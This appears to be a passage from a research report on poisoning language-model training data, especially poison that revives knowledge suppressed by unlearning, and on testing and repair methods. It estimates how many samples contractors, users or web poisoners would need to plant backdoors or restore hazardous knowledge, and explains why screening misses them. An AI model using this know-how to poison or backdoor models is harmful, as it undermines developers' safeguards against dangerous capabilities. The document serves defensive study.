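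The same doubt applies to activists who try to poison AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, and reports that such groups once got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. The claim most likely came from pages retrieved for that search rather than from training data. Another project, Poison Fountain, offers website owners an endless supply of faulty computer code to feed to crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, notes that nobody yet knows how many website owners will use it or whether AI companies can filter the code out.

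Lists of real attacks tend to be short and to include research studies. A memorandum by INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists four prominent real-world cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot from 2016, the Pravda network, the study by Carlini and colleagues, and a study on dosing the drug warfarin. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical" and also cites Carlini's work.

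The developers of Apertus, an open language model, put poisoned samples into its large pretraining run themselves. They included 50 different conversations twice each to study whether the planted behaviour survives later training, according to *Apertus* (2025). The experiment could provide useful evidence on small poison counts at a realistic scale, though it tests planted behaviours rather than unlearned knowledge.

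Companies say little about poison in their own data, so the absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A few harmless-looking samples that restored an unlearned subject would also be hard to notice, and a developer might well blame ordinary web text for its return. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an English article, OpenAI is one of the few companies to acknowledge that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts. This claim is second-hand, and a crawler can encounter poison that never reaches a model.

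### Contractors, customers and users

Fine-tuning data is usually much smaller than a web crawl and goes through fewer automatic filters, so someone with access to it can place samples far more reliably. A search found no measurements of how easily contractors, customers or users could do this. As a rough comparison, a contractor who writes 1% of a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples contributes 200, which is more than the 50 to 90 samples that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to try about 150,000 web pages to get 200 comments into the cleaned data.

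However, the company knows who its contractors are, and reviewers may read their work. Their samples also have to fit the assigned task, so passages close to the forget set could go unnoticed in biology explanations but not in Python code.

To reach a customer's fine-tuning run, an outsider would have to tamper with a dataset that the customer trusts. The 800 downloads that Carlini and colleagues counted show that people keep collecting data from old lists of addresses. Even specialists can be careless about the data they use. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of mistakes in research on the security of language models, lists training on scraped data without checking its integrity as one of them.

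Users have the easiest access, since anyone can open an account, but they have the least control. The developer decides which conversations to train on, and fine-tuning usually teaches the model to produce the replies, not the user's messages. If a developer used one conversation in 10,000, a poisoner would need about 100,000 conversations to expect ten in the training data, and would have to influence the model's replies in each. Users can also affect training by rating replies, but a rating adds no new text.

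*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends handling new data and user feedback as securely as the original training data. It advises organisations to verify datasets before using them, track where the data came from and have everyone who revises the data sign their changes. These measures would expose an outsider who altered a trusted dataset, but they would not stop a contractor who wrote the poisoned examples, because the contractor's signature would be genuine.

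## Testing and repairing a model after later training

A developer who can't be sure all the training data is clean can still retest the model after each training stage. Earlier test results no longer apply once the weights have changed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work in which a single fine-tuning step recovered forgotten knowledge.

Repeating the hazard questions shows whether the knowledge has come back, though it would miss knowledge that returns only when a prompt contains a trigger. It also doesn't show how easily the knowledge could be restored. To test that, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on a fixed amount of forget-set text, measure the score and discard the copy. If the copy recovers the knowledge after ten documents when an earlier version needed fifty, later training has weakened the unlearning, even if the ordinary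 score hasn't changed.

### A fixed relearning budget

Ataee and Triantafillou ran a test of this kind on models right after unlearning. They fine-tuned each model on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes in batches of four, or a little over 60 updates. The learning rate was 0.00001, and every model got the same amount of training. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 69.8% on WMDP's biology questions and 65.7% on other academic subjects.

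| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | Other subjects after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Align-then-unlearn | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

The reported gain in accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, was 6 points for DPO and 27 for RMU. DPO had little to regain because it had hidden very little. In biology, RMU, NPO and DPO all regained between 98% and 100% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. The budget was large enough to undo all three, so we can't tell from this test which would last longest against a few samples.

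A small gain in the relearning test can also mean that the model never unlearned anything, as with align-then-unlearn here, or that it has collapsed, as with gradient ascent. With the settings used here, RMU had no effect on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whose biology score was 81.5% before unlearning and 83.0% after. Its gain in the relearning test was 0.1 points. A developer who approved any model with a small gain would have approved this one, which still had all of its hazardous knowledge.

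TRIAGE, the evaluation framework that the paper introduces, tries to tell these cases apart by looking at the weights. For each weight θᵢ it computes

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the loss on a text, so Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It then measures how much the whole list of sensitivities changed during unlearning, relative to its original size. It does this separately for the forget set, related text worth keeping and general Wikipedia text. On the Wikipedia text the change was 0.2% for RMU and 15.3% for gradient ascent, which marks the second model as broken. The drop in general accuracy to 26.8% gives the same warning at much less cost. Across the 11 models they attacked, a larger change on the forget set went with a larger gain from relearning, but much of that may simply reflect how much each method had unlearned. Ataee and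 Triantafillou are careful to say that a large change doesn't prove the knowledge has gone.

The TRIAGE test used a single budget and only forget-set documents. A release test for poisoning would need several budgets, perhaps 5, 50 and 500 documents, to trace the start of the recovery curve. It would also need harmless and diluted samples. The TRIAGE budget may be far too small to test a durable model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, roughly 160 times as many steps as in the TRIAGE test. They also fine-tuned these models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the biology score unchanged. A developer could run this second check with little compute to see whether clean data alone brings an unlearned subject back.

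### Unlearning the poison

If the knowledge has returned, the simplest repair is to restore a copy of the model saved before the suspect stage and repeat that stage without the poisoned samples. This removes their influence completely, because the poison arrived after the unlearning. Repeating a short fine-tuning run takes little compute, but after a long round of continued pretraining, a developer might prefer to unlearn the poisoned samples from the finished model.

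Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this under generous conditions. They gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The models were ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They used four attacks:

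- Indiscriminate poison lowers an image classifier's accuracy in general.
- Targeted poison makes the classifier mislabel particular pictures.
- A backdoor makes GPT-2 give the attacker's answer when a review contains a trigger word.
- Gaussian poison adds random noise to some training inputs, which does no real harm but leaves a trace in the model.

The last of these is a measuring instrument. Let ξ be the noise added to one input, ε its standard deviation and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean version of that input. Pawelczyk and colleagues compute

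(g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

This measure averages zero over many inputs for a model that never trained on the noise. An average above zero after unlearning means the poisoned samples still influence the model. Most of the methods did well on a standard membership-inference test but still left traces of the poison that this measure detected.

None of the eight methods removed all the attacks. The best result came from continuing to train on the clean data. Indiscriminate poison in 1,250 images had lowered accuracy to 69.6%, and ten more passes over the clean data raised it to 86.7%. A classifier retrained without the poison reached 89.2%. But continued training usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Results also varied by model. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poison in ResNet-18 but not in GPT-2.

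Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned samples move the weights further than the same number of clean samples would, so a method with a limited budget can't move them all the way back. The other concerns direction. Write d for the change in the weights that would remove the poison's effect. A small training step on clean data with gradient g makes progress along d in proportion to

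−g · d

If d is perpendicular to the clean gradients, clean training never repairs the damage. Indiscriminate poison would be an exception because it spoils predictions on clean data, so the clean gradients point towards a repair. The evidence for both explanations comes from linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than a language model. In language models, backdoors fade slowly under clean training, which suggests that the directions aren't exactly perpendicular.

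Poison made of ordinary biology passages probably behaves differently, because clean training that includes biology could strengthen its effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

### When some of the poison stays hidden

A developer will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned samples. Goel and colleagues found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that retraining from scratch can fail even after 80% of the poison has been removed. In their test, poison made up 1% of the data. At that rate, a dataset of 50,000 images would contain 500 poisoned ones, and the 100 left after removal would be enough to teach the new model the same backdoor.

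Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, tried to remove a backdoor from image classifiers using only the known part of the poison. Their method doesn't retrain. For each weight it estimates an importance K for the known poison and an importance A for the training data as a whole. If K is more than α times A, the method shrinks the weight by the factor

min(λA / K, 1)

where α and λ are settings. The undiscovered images carry the same trigger, so they presumably depend on the same weights. They also make up so little of the training data that they hardly affect A. The method lowers α in small steps, changing more weights each time, until the model stops giving the attacker's label for most of the known poison.

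Schoepf and colleagues scored each repair by how often the classifier correctly labeled images with the trigger, compared with a model trained without any poison. The average was 18% with no repair, 41% after retraining without the known poison and 94% with their method, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points. These averages cover cases where the developer knew between 10% and 100% of the poison. With a single known sample, their method still reached 68%, while retraining achieved almost nothing.

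This probably wouldn't work as well for revived knowledge. A backdoor's samples share a trigger that ordinary data lacks, so some weights may matter for the poison and little else. Biology passages have no such marker, so the weights that matter for them would matter for all biology. Shrinking those weights would be another crude attempt to unlearn the subject.

### Tracing an answer back to its samples

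The developer may start with no known poison at all, only a model that answers something it shouldn't. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, trace such behaviour back to the training data. They build on influence functions, which estimate how much a training sample s contributed to the model's output on a test input t:

influence = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(s)

This resembles the earlier dot product of two gradients, with a correction H⁻¹ for the curvature of the training loss. Used directly, it did poorly at identifying poisoned samples. Li, Li and colleagues therefore change the test image in many ways, for example by blurring or rotating it and giving it a random label, and recompute the influence each time. The influence of a poisoned sample drops consistently, while that of a clean one shows no clear pattern. They flag the samples whose influence drops under nearly every change, then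 retrain the model without them.

Tests covered three attacks on each of two image datasets. Retraining reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, whereas the best competing methods did so in three. The method needs only one input on which the model misbehaves, and a developer whose model has relearned hazardous biology would have many such inputs.

However, only 2% to 37% of the flagged samples were poisoned, depending on the case. In one case the method found all 125 poisoned images but must have flagged about 4,300 images in total, almost 9% of the dataset. Discarding that much ordinary data is tolerable before retraining, but using the same list as a forget set is riskier. Two unlearning methods that act directly on the flagged samples removed the poison but also reduced the classifier's accuracy.

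Continued training on the remaining data worked about as well as full retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues had found that continued training typically failed against Witches' Brew, an attack tested in both studies, on the same kind of network. The two studies used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

Witches' Brew is also a counterexample to the rule that any remaining poison is enough for an attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10, Li, Li and colleagues found only 19.4% of its poisoned images, but removing those reduced the attack's success to zero. Removing the other 80.6% instead left it at 100%. The attack depended on a minority of the images, so a developer who removes the right ones can stop it without finding the rest. This may not hold for revived knowledge, where any ten biology passages might work as well as any other ten. The experiments also covered only image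 classifiers, and in a language model's training data, the samples with the most influence on a biology answer could well be ordinary biology text rather than poison.

### Screening the data before training

Keeping poisoned samples out would avoid the need to trace them later. Dataset hashes and delayed snapshots protect against tampering with known sources, but they don't check the content of new samples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that organisations often collect instruction data from crowdworkers or open communities and struggle to check it.

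Automatic screening has done poorly in recent tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge of quality. In most configurations they found no poisoned examples, because the examples looked like ordinary, relevant training data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried discarding the half of the data with the highest loss, on the theory that poison is harder to learn. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the data at random would. Openly harmful content should be easier to screen for, but An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that screens for it detect much less when the harmful text sits inside an otherwise harmless sample.

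All three papers study attacks with aims other than undoing unlearning. For a model that has unlearned biology, the harder problem is benign relearning, in which training on harmless biology passages can restore the forgotten knowledge. Even a perfectly accurate filter for the forgotten content would let those passages through.

A better screen would measure each sample's effect on the particular model being trained. *Antibody* (2026) lists methods that come closer, including one that uses influence functions to find poison before fine-tuning and an audit agent that compares the model before and after fine-tuning. A developer could adapt the influence-function method by scoring each sample on how similar its gradient is to that of a hidden answer. This screen would probably also reject useful biology samples, and it might miss a weak effect spread over thousands of samples.

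### Unlearning again after every stage

A developer can repeat the original unlearning after each training stage without having to find the poison. Ataee and Triantafillou's unlearning runs took only 10 to 15 minutes on three graphics processors, though the largest laboratories' models would need far more computation.

The bigger problem with repeated unlearning is likely to be damage to the model's other abilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) explains that each new round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already degraded. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning several sets of data one after another did more harm to language models than unlearning each set separately from the original weights, and that the difference grew with every round.

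Later rounds of unlearning can also partly undo earlier ones. In *CATA* (2026), a model that unlearned several classes one after another partly regained the first ones. *ICU-Bench* (2026) reports similar recovery for some methods during a sequence of 100 unlearning tasks on models that handle both images and text. Ordinary learning can have the same effect. In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025), an image classifier recovered some of its accuracy on unlearned classes after learning new, similar ones, even though the old images were no longer in its training data.

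These studies mostly used a new forget set in each round. A limited search found no test of repeating the same unlearning after each stage of training. Rebounds should matter less in that case, because every round covers the whole forget set again, but damage could still build up. With RMU, for example, the developer has to choose a reference model for the retain term. If the reference is the model from just before the new round, the term preserves any damage from earlier rounds. Using the model from before the first round instead makes the term work against what the model learned in later training.

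A developer could avoid the problem by keeping a copy that has never been through unlearning, doing all later training on that copy, and unlearning once before each release. Poison could not revive hidden knowledge in the copy, because unlearning has not hidden any, and no damage would carry over from one release to the next. Poison could still teach the model something new, such as a response to a trigger that the unlearning doesn't reach. The developer would also have to guard the copy, since all of its hazardous knowledge would be accessible.

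Either way, the last round of unlearning hides the knowledge again without removing it, and the protection ends when someone trains the released model. If customers fine-tune through the developer's own interface, the developer could unlearn and test each finished model before serving it, though this might undo some of the fine-tuning the customer paid for. The developer can't do this for copies that people have downloaded.
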